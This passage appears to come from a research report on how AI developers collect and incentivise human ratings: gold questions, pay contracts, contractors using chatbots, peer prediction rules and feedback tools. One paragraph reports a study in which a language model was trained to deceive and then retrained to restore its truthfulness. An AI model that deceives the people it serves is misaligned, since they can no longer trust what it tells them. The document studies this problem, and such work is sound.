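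The figure for repeats could also be too high. The formula assumes that a rater who skims a pair the first time will skim it again. If lapses happen at random, a rater who is careful half the time gives two careful verdicts on only a quarter of the repeated pairs and gives the same verdict twice on 60% of them. About 20 repeats would then be enough.

A developer can realistically find raters who are careless half the time, but finding those who are careless on one pair in five takes weeks of data on each person. Gold questions and repeats work well together, because a rater who always picks the longer answer passes the repeats but fails gold questions in which the shorter answer is right.

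### A single bonus or pay that rises with quality

Once a developer can measure care, it can pay for it. The simplest contract adds a fixed bonus for anyone who reaches a pass mark. A linear contract raises pay in step with the measured quality, for example by paying $1 for each percentage point of matching repeats. In the example above, full care earns $90 per batch on average and half care earns $70. A rater will therefore prefer full care to half care if the extra effort is worth less than $20 to them. (Developers can also base pay on how raters' answers compare with one another's.)

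Luck affects pay under either contract. A fully careful rater's linear pay would typically vary by about $5 from batch to batch with 40 repeats, and by about $2.40 with 160. Most people dislike uncertain pay, so the developer has to offer more on average to make the job worth taking. This extra cost is a large part of what the developer loses because it can't observe effort directly.

A noisy check makes pay depend more on chance. A rater taking full care agrees with the expert only nine percentage points more often than one taking half care, so the developer would have to pay about $2.22 per point to create the same $20 incentive. With 40 checks, a careful rater's pay would then typically vary by about $16 by chance, nearly as much as the incentive.

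Liu, Wang and colleagues compared both contracts with an ideal in which the developer could see exactly how careful each rater was. The developer's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under linear pay, where *n* is the number of checked items, and in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under a pass-or-fail bonus. Going from 100 checked items to 400 cuts the loss to a quarter under linear pay, but only to about 44% under a bonus.

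The bonus does worse because raters adjust to it. Suppose raters earn it if at least 80% of their repeated ratings match. Someone who is careful 90% of the time matches 86% on average, so they pass about 90% of the time with 40 repeats and 99% with 160. A more accurate test therefore makes it safer to slack off a little. But as raters become less careful and their average match rate falls towards 80%, they still risk losing the whole bonus through bad luck. Under linear pay, each lapse lowers their pay slightly, and good and bad luck average out.

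The proof of this advantage assumes that raters dislike risk and can choose any degree of care. If they didn't mind risk, linear pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks. If they could choose only from a few fixed levels of care, such as reading everything or reading nothing, a bonus would be better than linear pay, because its loss would shrink exponentially. The rates describe what happens as checks accumulate, so they don't show which contract is better with 40 checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues also point out that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over the standard of work.

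Both papers use theory to support their claims about contracts, and the later version of the paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues adds simulations. Neither paper tested different contracts on real raters. A developer who tries linear pay should base it partly on gold questions, since paying raters only for giving the same answer when a question is repeated would reward anyone who always picks the longer answer.

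### Does extra pay improve the work?

The closest experiments on pay used tasks with right answers. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) reports that proofreaders on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, found 1.3 more typos on average when they could earn a bonus for good performance. But a bonus with no conditions also improved their work. The workers may have been grateful, since they learned of the bonus only after accepting the job. Or they may have treated all pay as conditional, since buyers on Mechanical Turk can usually reject work and refuse to pay.

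*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tested both clearer instructions and bonus pay. Some annotators received the basic £4.50, and others could earn a further £3 for accuracy. Clear rules and the bonus were both associated with more accurate work, but both also made it slower. A developer who pays by the hour would also pay for the extra time.

These results may not carry over to preferences. A proofreader who tries harder finds more typos, but someone who rereads two good recipes may still not prefer either. Liu, Cai and colleagues used preference data in their experiment, but they offered everyone the same bonus, so the experiment can't show what effect the bonus had.

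A developer can test whether better pay makes raters more careful by randomly assigning them to ordinary pay, higher pay or a bonus, then comparing their accuracy on gold questions and their consistency on repeated ones. In the careful-or-guess model, raising the share of careful votes from 70% to 80% reduces the number of votes needed by about 23%, so the developer would break even if each vote cost 30% more. Clearer instructions are worth testing first, because they may achieve the same improvement for less.

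### The people who review ChatGPT conversations

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two reports on contractors who do this work for OpenAI. In the first, Cox describes Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors judge ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. A contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. Under the guidelines, a good answer fits the user's intent, is accurate and helpful, and is written in a clear, suitably warm style. Contractors are also supposed to mark down flattery and answers in which ChatGPT presents itself as human.

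The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI told Cox that it filters conversations to remove personal information, but acknowledged that the filter can miss some. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models.

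The written summary and critique give OpenAI more evidence of care than a bare vote would, but reviewers can easily have a chatbot write them. For the second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which have more than ten thousand contractors. All three said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One of the three admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be their termination letter. Mercor, which supplies contractors for this work, told 404 Media that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

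On OpenAI's projects, a second group of contractors checks raters' submissions for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. An internal document tells these reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of a single clue, and not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. They mustn't tell a rater why they suspect AI, because the rater could then hide it better. That rule is sensible, but it means an honest rater who writes like a chatbot can't rebut the reasons for the suspicion.

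Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Random choices dilute the result, while each deliberately wrong choice cancels a careful one. A rater who always picked the worst answer would answer repeated questions identically, but gold questions would expose them quickly because they'd score far below the 50% expected from guessing.

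These accounts come from a handful of anonymous people, so they show that the problem exists in professional AI training but not how common it is. One contractor estimated that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 10%.

### How common AI-written judgements are

The best evidence so far comes from research participants on Prolific. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 participants who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched their chat times with 712,930 submissions to Prolific. An AI classifier then checked whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of the response. On 100 submissions, agreement between the classifier and a human had a kappa of 0.76.

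Although 68.4% of these people had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that share did not rise over more than three years. About half of the affected submissions included ratings, choices or other answers in a fixed format. Five percent of participants accounted for 64.1% of the affected submissions.

Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same as for the rest. Where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI, they approved all 60 submissions that had a payment decision. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended answers, so it would miss AI-generated ratings and choices.

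The 1% figure could be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories and 76.5% of the participants also used other AI services. It could also be too high, because the study included only regular ChatGPT users, who are probably more likely than others on Prolific to use it for their submissions. The figure may well be higher for professional AI trainers, because AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies.

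AI use also varies greatly between platforms. In surveys of 250 people in total, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found signs of AI in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data, since people who stop using AI may put in no more effort than before.

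Researchers often don't know how to spot AI-written answers from crowdworkers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, most often because of the style or an unusually fast finish. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed them more often, which suggests that others were missing them. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

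Writing style can't reveal that a rater used a chatbot when the whole response is a click, and the usual checks for care don't help much. A chatbot processes the whole text, so it will find an instruction hidden in the middle of an answer. It will also do well on gold questions that a reward model selected because their answers were obvious. A dataset full of AI-assisted choices could therefore seem to come from unusually careful raters.

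If 1% of votes come from AI, they can shift a win rate by at most one percentage point. A higher share becomes a serious problem, because raters who consult the same chatbot will favour the same kinds of answer, which adds bias instead of noise. A few workers account for most of the AI use, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker across many studies as well as checking individual responses. For a developer, this means keeping each rater's speed, scores on gold questions and answers to repeated questions from one project to the next, and having a person review the whole record before withholding anyone's pay.

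## Rewarding honest answers when there is no answer key

Gold questions only work where one answer is plainly right, and most questions about preferences have no such answer. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for those questions. The rules set a rater's pay by comparing their answers with other raters' answers, so that careful, honest answers earn the most as long as the other raters are honest too. These rules are designed for raters who care only about pay, so they don't account for people who misreport to steer a model.

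### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two raters whenever they give the same verdict on the same answer. Suppose two careful raters label a chatbot's recipes "good" or "bad". They both say "good" for 72% of recipes, both say "bad" for 12%, and disagree on 16%, so they get paid 84% of the time. If they both label every recipe "good", they get paid every time without reading any of them.

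Output agreement can also tempt a rater to lie, even one who has done the work and whose colleague is honest. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. People have a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% if it is low. Someone who has a bad experience should still think there is a 54% chance that the next person will have a good one, so if they are paid only for agreeing, they can expect to earn more by saying theirs was good.

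### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, pay for agreement on a shared item minus agreement on unrelated items:

payment = agreement on the same answer − agreement expected from the two raters' verdicts on other answers

Each careful rater in the recipe example says "good" 80% of the time, so on unrelated recipes they would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Honesty therefore earns 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16 per recipe. Two raters who always say "good" earn 1 − 1 = 0, and so do two who say "good" at random 80% of the time. (This payment is the top line of the formula for Cohen's kappa.)

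A rater who has read the recipe doesn't gain by lying, either. If they think the recipe is bad, an honest colleague will agree 60% of the time (12 out of 20), but calls only 20% of unrelated recipes bad. Saying "bad" therefore earns 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 points on average, while saying "good" earns 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40. The developer can multiply the payments to cover the effort of reading. If the rater values that effort at 20 cents per recipe, each point has to be worth more than $1.25.

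Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that every item really is good or bad, that careful raters are right more often than not, and that careless ones can only guess. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other stable pattern of behaviour pays raters more than careful honesty. In one that pays the same, every rater reads carefully and then reports the opposite of their judgement. That would be hard to organise, and they show that a developer can prevent it by giving each item some chance, however small, of going to a trusted, honest rater.

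The rule has three weaknesses for a developer collecting opinions on AI answers:

- It pays little when nearly all answers are good. The figures in the example fit raters who are right 91% of the time about recipes of which 86% are good. If 98% were good, the same raters would earn less than 0.03 per recipe.
- It penalises unusual tastes. Someone whose preferences have nothing to do with other people's earns nothing on average by being honest, and someone with opposite preferences loses money.
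- It is noisy. A fully careful rater matches an honest colleague 84% of the time and a half-careful one 76%, so it takes about 270 shared recipes to tell them apart, compared with about 25 gold questions. But every recipe that two people judge counts towards the 270, so the developer doesn't have to write any special questions.

### Treating a verdict as a prediction

The original peer prediction rule, by Miller and colleagues, needs only one shared item. The developer treats each report as a prediction of what the next rater will say, and pays according to how accurate it was. In their example, a good experience implies a 71% chance that the next person's will also be good, and a bad one implies 54%. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what the next rater actually reports. Someone who had a bad experience can therefore expect

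honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

false report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Honesty gives the better score, and the developer can add a constant to make the payments positive. Raters don't have to calculate anything, but they must trust the developer's probabilities. The developer might estimate these from past ratings, but honesty might not give the better score if raters have different expectations.

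The rule also doesn't prevent collusion. Two raters who always report a good experience score ln 0.71 = −0.34 each, while two honest raters average −0.63. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each rater's partner at random after the reports are in, and funding each payment from another rater's account so that the group as a whole can't gain.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gets the expectations from the raters. Everyone gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. The score for an answer depends on whether it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

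score = ln (share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, and a second score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that either 20% or 40% of people prefer a vegan carbonara to the classic one, with equal probability. Those who prefer the vegan one take their own taste as evidence for the higher figure and predict 33%, while the others predict 29%. With many honest respondents, the scores are:

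| True share who prefer vegan | Score for saying "vegan" | Score for saying "classic" |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| 20% | −0.39 | +0.13 |

Someone who prefers the vegan recipe thinks 40% is twice as likely as 20%, so they expect +0.05 from answering "vegan" and −0.06 from answering "classic". Someone who prefers the classic recipe expects +0.01 from honesty and −0.10 from lying. Unlike output agreement, this method therefore gives even people who know they are in the minority a higher expected reward for honesty.

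Under the truth serum, if everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone else will too, they all score zero. But people could still swap the two labels in both their answers and their predictions, and earn as much as if they were honest. The method also requires many people per question and shared starting beliefs, though Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that people in public datasets often start from very different beliefs. Later versions work with as few as two or three people, but a developer who wants opinions on thousands of chatbot answers would still have to ask for a prediction with each opinion.

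### When the best average isn't enough

All these guarantees are about average scores. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that raters may care more about reaching a bonus threshold or avoiding a bad result, and they can then prefer a dishonest strategy even though its average score is lower.

In a batch of two recipes that both raters judge, each recipe serves as the unrelated item for the other. With the earlier figures, honest raters score 1 in 17.3% of batches, 0 in 81.4% and −1 in 1.3%. A rater who says "good" both times always scores 0. If raters could lose the job over a negative score, saying "good" both times is the safe choice, even though honest answers score 0.16 on average.

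A high bonus threshold can instead tempt raters to say "bad" regardless of their opinion. A rule called the peer truth serum pays raters who agree 1 divided by their verdict's usual frequency, so agreement on rare verdicts pays more. If 80% of verdicts are "good" and 20% are "bad", agreement on "good" pays 1.25 and agreement on "bad" pays 5. Honesty earns an average of 1.5 per recipe, while always saying "bad" earns only 1. But always saying "bad" earns the payment of 5 on 20% of recipes, compared with 12% for honesty. A rater who needs that payment to reach a bonus therefore has a better chance if they say "bad".

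Honesty is stochastically dominant if, whatever the threshold *t*, no other strategy has a better chance of reaching it:

P(honest score ≥ t) ≥ P(any other strategy's score ≥ t)

Any pay that rises with the score, including a threshold bonus, will then favour honesty. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues found that none of three widely studied rules has this property without strong assumptions.

One remedy, which Miller and colleagues had already suggested for people who dislike risk, is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. On a scale from −1 to 1, an average score of 0.16 becomes a 58% chance of winning and a score of 0 becomes 50%. Because the rater can only win or lose, the strategy with the highest average score also gives the best chance of winning. But a single draw discards most of the information in a batch. For output agreement on 100 answers, it makes the score ten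 times less sensitive to effort relative to its random variation. Splitting the batch into groups and holding a draw for each recovers some of the lost sensitivity.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues propose a new rule, enforced agreement, which sets a quota for each verdict. Suppose the quota for 100 recipes is 80 "good" and 20 "bad". If a rater says "good" 90 times, the software changes ten of those verdicts, picked at random, to "bad", and then pays the rater for each verdict that matches a colleague's. Someone who always says "good" has 20 verdicts changed and matches an honest colleague 80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 68 times on average, compared with 84 for an honest rater who happens to meet the quota. Since 20 recipes will count as bad anyway, raters do better to pick out the bad ones themselves than to leave it to chance.

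With two possible verdicts, this makes honesty stochastically dominant for any quota, provided that raters' honest opinions are positively correlated and the colleague is honest. The guarantee fails with three or more verdicts, so the rule suits thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings and simple pairwise choices but not star ratings. In simulations with 50 raters, getting high effort cost less with enforced agreement and a threshold bonus than with other peer prediction rules and linear pay. This doesn't contradict Liu, Wang and colleagues' case for linear pay, because their raters were risk-averse and the raters in these simulations weren't.

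### Do people respond to these rules?

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment rules and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. Most are so complicated that people can't see how their answers affect their pay, so the incentive has little effect.

The most discouraging test is a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Lehmann describes. Workers on Mechanical Turk played many rounds of a simple peer prediction game in which they received a signal and chose what to report. They could see what each combination of reports would pay, and they soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth. A control group on fixed pay was more honest. However, honesty took no effort in this game, so fixed pay might not have the same advantage when raters must read two long answers. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling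 Focal* (2016) adds that nobody told the workers honesty was a stable strategy, whereas a real surveyor would encourage honesty.

The truth serum has done better. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies that gave people names and terms, a third of them made up, and asked which they recognised. According to Lehmann, people paid by their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer made-up items than people on a flat fee, even when everyone earned a little extra for each item they claimed to know. In another of these experiments, people said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity when nothing was at stake and 47% under the truth serum. People who actually had to pay gave 44%.

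But in most of these experiments, the researchers told participants that honesty would maximise their pay and didn't explain the rule. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it could work just as well without any scoring. Better evidence for the rule comes from an experiment in which people got no such promise but saw their scores after each answer, and became more accurate as they went on. The promise is also risky for a developer, because it may be untrue if other raters are dishonest, and raters who find out may stop trusting the instructions.

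Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested effort more directly, in an experiment that Lehmann also reviews. Participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles was correct, and could do extra unpaid tasks to get clues. The researchers explained the payments in full without hinting that honesty was best. People whose pay depended on other participants' guesses did more of the extra tasks than people on fixed pay, but fewer than people paid for being right. So peer-based pay can increase effort, though paying for correct answers works better when those answers are known.

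None of these experiments asked people to choose between two chatbot answers. Until one does, a developer can pay raters as usual and use the chance-corrected score only to monitor data quality, since raters have little reason to game a score that doesn't affect their pay.

Such rules may be easier to apply to AI models, because training can raise a model's score without anyone explaining the rule to it. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored each model's answer by how much it helped another model predict a third model's answer. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive. This worked even when the predicting model had only 135 million parameters.

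### When raters share a shortcut

Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, two raters can earn more by always clicking on the longer answer than by judging honestly. The rule assumes that a rater who doesn't read can only guess, but raters can see at a glance which answer is longer. Their reward is how often they agree on the same pair, minus how often their choices would match on unrelated pairs. Suppose honest raters agree on 73% of pairs, as OpenAI's researchers did on summaries, and choose the left-hand answer half the time. They each earn 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23. If both always click on the longer answer, and it is also on the left half the time, they agree on every pair and each earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

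A rater can profit from this shortcut even if everyone else is honest. Someone who always clicked on the longer answer would match voters like those in *RSI Arena* 72% of the time and earn 0.22, almost as much as in the honest example.

Raters who consult the same chatbot create a similar problem, since they too will agree for reasons other than their own judgement. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the developer also ask an AI model to judge the pairs. The developer then subtracts agreement only on unrelated pairs that received the same AI verdict. If the AI chose the left-hand answer in two pairs, raters who copy it will say "left" for both, so their agreement on one cancels out their agreement on the other. The table assumes that honest raters match the AI's choice 70% of the time:

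| What both raters do | Pay for agreement | Minus agreement on any unrelated pair | Minus agreement on pairs with the same AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Always choose the left-hand answer | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the same AI verdicts | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

The same correction should work for length. The developer knows which answer is longer, so it can subtract agreement on pairs where the longer answer was on the same side.

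In practice the cancellation is incomplete, because a chatbot doesn't always give the same verdict twice. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 real comparisons of AI answers. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common verdict. A randomly chosen real rater outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. The new method was also steadier, whereas each of the others did worse than guessing in a tenth of the simulated crowds. The researchers counted all the original raters as honest, so if some had been cheating, the true accuracy could be different.

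An 85% success rate is useful for judging a dataset but is weak evidence that a particular rater cheated. Suppose one rater in 100 copies an AI, and a cut-off catches half of the copiers but also flags 5% of honest raters. The cut-off would then flag about ten honest raters for every copier it catches.

The correction also depends on the developer using the same model as the cheats. When the simulated cheats used a different one, their verdicts often stayed correlated with those of honest raters even after the correction. The guarantee covers raters who copy or guess on some or all items, but not those who form their own opinion and then blend it with the AI's.

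A harder problem is that honest raters can receive smaller rewards as AI verdicts come closer to people's own, because the method credits only what raters add to the AI's verdict. If honest raters matched the AI 80% of the time instead of 70%, and still agreed with each other 73% of the time, their reward would fall from 0.15 to 0.05.

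## Getting useful feedback from unpaid users and guarding against interested ones

Payment can influence paid raters, but most chatbot users earn nothing for their feedback, so a developer has to offer them something else or rely on their goodwill. A few users are too eager to answer because they have a stake in the result.

### Why most users stay silent

Unpaid feedback is what economists call a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed. Suppose someone spends 20 seconds explaining what was wrong with a carbonara recipe, and the resulting improvement saves each of a million users a thousandth of a second. The explanation saves 1,000 seconds in total, but the person who wrote it gets back only a thousandth of a second. *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2016) applies the idea to shopping reviews, which buyers will tend to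 write too rarely unless they enjoy helping strangers or get something in return.

Users who give feedback without pay aren't a random sample. In the survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, ChatGPT's feedback features seemed to appeal more to frequent users and to people who knew about AI or data science.

The effort of giving feedback can also deter users who would themselves benefit from giving it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that users gave up on a conversation when continuing no longer seemed worth the effort. Before that, many gave vague replies such as "try again" or "that's not right", because they had no easy way to specify what to change and where. These replies led to more poor answers, which gave users even less reason to explain themselves. Some users may also hold back because a reviewer could read the conversation.

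### What developers offer instead of money

The most direct reward for giving feedback is a better answer right away. Someone who types "it should be vegan" gets a vegan recipe, and has no reason to lie, since a false complaint would produce the wrong recipe. But this reward mainly draws feedback from people who still have a problem and think the chatbot can solve it. They also tend to mention only what matters for the next answer, so a vegan who rejects a recipe containing bacon has no reason to add that it gave the wrong cooking time for the bacon.

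Personalisation rewards users for their feedback over later conversations. If a 20-second explanation saves a user two seconds on each return visit, they recover the time after ten visits. That takes ten days for someone who asks for recipes every day and five years for someone who visits twice a year, so frequent users will be over-represented. Personalisation will also change the feedback itself, because a thumbs up now means "do this for me again". A person might withhold one from an excellent birthday poem for fear of getting more poems. Users often can't tell whether their feedback will change the model for everyone or only for them, and Tahaei and three co-authors found that most feedback tools didn't explain this.

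Arena offers free access to leading models and collects votes from the people who use them. This attracts people who like comparing models or don't want to pay for them, and some of their prompts will be tests instead of real tasks. The site reveals the models' names after any vote, even a careless one, which gives curious visitors another reason to vote.

A company can also show users that it is listening. Some of the eBay users Tahaei's team interviewed doubted that anyone would read their feedback or fix the problem. A form designed for AI features made them more confident, and several took a thank-you message as a sign that the company would take them seriously. Promising a personal reply would reassure users more, but it would probably attract people who want help with their own case. A few interviewees asked for links to customer service, and a separate support link can keep requests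 for help out of the feedback data.

### Where feedback tools go wrong

The interviews were the last stage of the October 2026 study Tahaei's team carried out with eBay. The researchers first inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features, so they documented the feedback tools in the other 32. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and legal staff, each assessed three of 12 selected products against 11 criteria, such as how easy the feedback button was to find.

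Some products hid the feedback button until the user hovered over the answer or pressed and held it. Others had a button on their website but not in their mobile app. The lists of reasons for a thumbs down included phrases like "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", which mean little to most people. These lists always covered the quality of the answer but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. Nearly every tool asked for negative feedback, but far fewer asked for positive feedback in the same detail, so developers learned less about what to keep.

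A more serious problem for anyone who analyses the data is that people had different ideas of what they were rating. When an answer combined text with recommended products, some thought the thumbs underneath rated the recommendations, and others thought they rated the whole answer or the feature in general. A thumbs down meant for a bad recommendation could then count against good text in the training data.

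The researchers designed a prototype with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that opened an optional form. The form offered eight reasons and a text box, and users could withdraw it within six seconds of sending it. Thirteen eBay users tried the prototype in one-hour video interviews. They imagined a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and showed how they would report it.

All 13 participants noticed thumbs placed below the answer. But when a problem seemed harmful or technical, some ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it, because they thought the thumbs only recorded a vote. A developer who monitors only the thumbs-down count could therefore miss some of the worst failures. Most participants also didn't realise, or weren't sure, that they could select more than one reason. The word "unsafe" made them think mainly of physical danger. Five-star ratings were less popular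 than thumbs, and one participant complained that they had "too many shades of gray".

Tahaei's team recommends:

- clearly visible thumbs directly below the answer, with a label such as "Share feedback"
- six to eight short reasons, including "Other", with an instruction to choose all that apply
- an optional text box, and a send button that works even if the user adds nothing to the thumb
- a separate "Report a problem" link for serious cases
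- a sentence on how the feedback will benefit the user, not just the company.

They also suggest moving the most popular reasons to the top of the list. This saves users time, but people are more likely to pick what they see first, so a reason could stay popular partly because of its position. A developer who wants to compare counts from month to month should keep the order fixed or randomise it.

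Thirteen participants are enough for these interviews to be good evidence of where people get confused. The interviews can't show whether more people would use the new form, because participants received $50 each and were responding to imagined problems while a researcher watched. eBay funded the study, employs two of its four authors and reviewed the manuscript, although the two outside researchers ran the interviews. eBay plans to use a version of the prototype, and an A/B test could then measure how many people respond and how many of their reports lead to a fix.

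### Paying customers for reviews

Shopping and travel sites have tested payment on a much larger scale. Fradkin and Holtz (2021), in *More Reviews May Not Help*, analysed an experiment that Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016 on about 655,000 listings with no reviews. If a guest hadn't left a review about eight days after checking out, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review, good or bad.

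The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24.17% to 37.01%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41. If the coupon didn't affect the ratings of people who would have reviewed anyway, the extra reviews averaged about 4.28 stars, and just under half of them gave five. The coupon brought in guests with more ordinary experiences. It didn't get everyone to leave a review, though, and guests who still left none were more likely to have complained to customer service than those who left one.

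Airbnb gained little from the extra reviews. Each one increased bookings by about 9% over the next 120 days, but the stays were shorter, so nights sold and revenue did not detectably change. Later guests were no more satisfied. Most listings would soon have had a review from someone else, and Airbnb showed star ratings only after three reviews, rounding the average to the nearest half star. Airbnb also gave out nearly three coupons, with a total face value of $72, for each extra review, because many went to guests who would have responded to the reminder alone.

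The same reasoning applies to ratings of AI answers. If a developer already has enough thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to choose between two versions, paying for more won't help. Paying makes more sense when a new feature has hardly any ratings, or to get ratings from a random sample of users who wouldn't otherwise respond.

A cheaper approach is to mention what other people do. Burtch, Hong and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulating Online Reviews by Combining Financial Incentives and Social Norms*, worked with a children's clothing shop on TMall, a Chinese shopping site. They randomly assigned 2,000 buyers to five groups of roughly 400:

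| Text message to the buyer | Reviews | Length compared with a plain request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Similar |
| Plain request for a review | 27 | – |
| Request and a coupon worth about $1.50 | 73 | Similar |
| Request, mentioning that 3,786 buyers had written reviews last month | 41 | Longer |
| Request with both | 70 | Longer |

The coupon greatly increased the number of reviews, and mentioning other buyers made them longer. Combining the two did both, and reviews were about 50% longer than after a plain request. The rise from 27 to 41 could be due to chance, and a longer review isn't necessarily more useful. But telling users truthfully how many others gave feedback last month costs nothing, so a chatbot developer could easily test it.

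### Does payment buy praise?

In the Airbnb experiment, payment lowered the average rating because it changed who responded. Payment can also change what people say, especially if it comes from the seller they are rating.

For *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, Cabral and Li (2012) sold USB drives on eBay and offered some buyers $1 or $2 for feedback. Among buyers who received the drive promptly, 76% left feedback without a reward, 79% for $1 and 93% for $2, and all of it was positive. They then deliberately waited two weeks before shipping. Negative or neutral feedback made up 5 of 12 responses without a reward, 3 of 12 with $1 and 1 of 11 with $2. These groups are tiny, but the pattern is consistent with buyers feeling grateful or obliged to the seller.

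On Taobao, another Chinese shopping site, sellers funded rewards for comments, but Taobao's software decided which buyers earned them, based on how informative a comment was and not on whether it was favourable. Li and colleagues studied nearly seven million purchases and found that buyers left more detailed comments on an item in months when it carried a reward, while the share of positive ratings fell very slightly. Sales of the item were also nearly 30% higher in those months, or 36% higher according to the published version, *Buying reputation as a signal of quality* (2020). The researchers think buyers took the offer as a sign that the seller expected good reviews. But this wasn't an experiment, and sellers, who chose when to offer rewards, may have made other improvements at the same time.

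Payment from the platform doesn't guarantee neutral reviews either. *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform* reports that reviews on one site became significantly more positive after the site started paying for them. *Text Performance on the Vine Stage* found reviews from Amazon's own incentive programme to be less impartial than ordinary ones but more coherent and detailed. Such reviews could therefore be more useful for finding a product's faults than for estimating how many customers like it.

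An AI company that rewards feedback on its own chatbot is in the same position as the eBay seller, because it is paying people to judge its own product. It should state that negative feedback earns the same reward, and compare the ratings of a randomly chosen paid group with those of an unpaid one. Taobao's method of paying for informative comments predates chatbots that can write plausible ones in seconds, so a company that copied it today would need to check that the comments matched what had happened in the conversation.

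### When a low score hurts someone

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. They attributed much of the rise in an online labour market to clients giving freelancers higher scores without being more satisfied. Better service could explain some of the increase across the five marketplaces.

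A low score can reduce a freelancer's future work, and the client who gave it may then feel guilty or receive an angry message. How much a score harms a freelancer depends on what others get. A 4 is harmless when the average is 4.0, but once the average reaches 4.8, a 4 looks like a warning, so a considerate client gives a 5, which pushes the average up further. Eventually nearly everyone has close to 5 stars, and the scores hardly distinguish good freelancers from mediocre ones.

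Sellers can also put direct pressure on raters. Li and colleagues report that Taobao sellers could see buyers' phone numbers, and that some called buyers repeatedly to ask them to change a bad rating. Many unhappy buyers left a neutral rating instead. In 2014, Airbnb reduced the risk of retaliation by hiding the host's and guest's reviews until both were submitted or 14 days had passed.

Most of this pressure disappears when people rate a machine. A chatbot doesn't lose income after a thumbs down, and it can't phone the user about it. This fits evidence from Chatbot Arena, where "both are bad" votes on unchanged models became more common over time. Ratings are still likely to be inflated when they also reflect on a person, such as a colleague who built the tool or a support worker who supervises it. In those cases, it helps to collect ratings privately and show that person only averages.

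### How exaggeration pays

Some people care more about the result than about any reward. A campaigner might want a chatbot to favour one side of an argument, and a company might want its own model to rank first. Peer prediction does not protect against such people.

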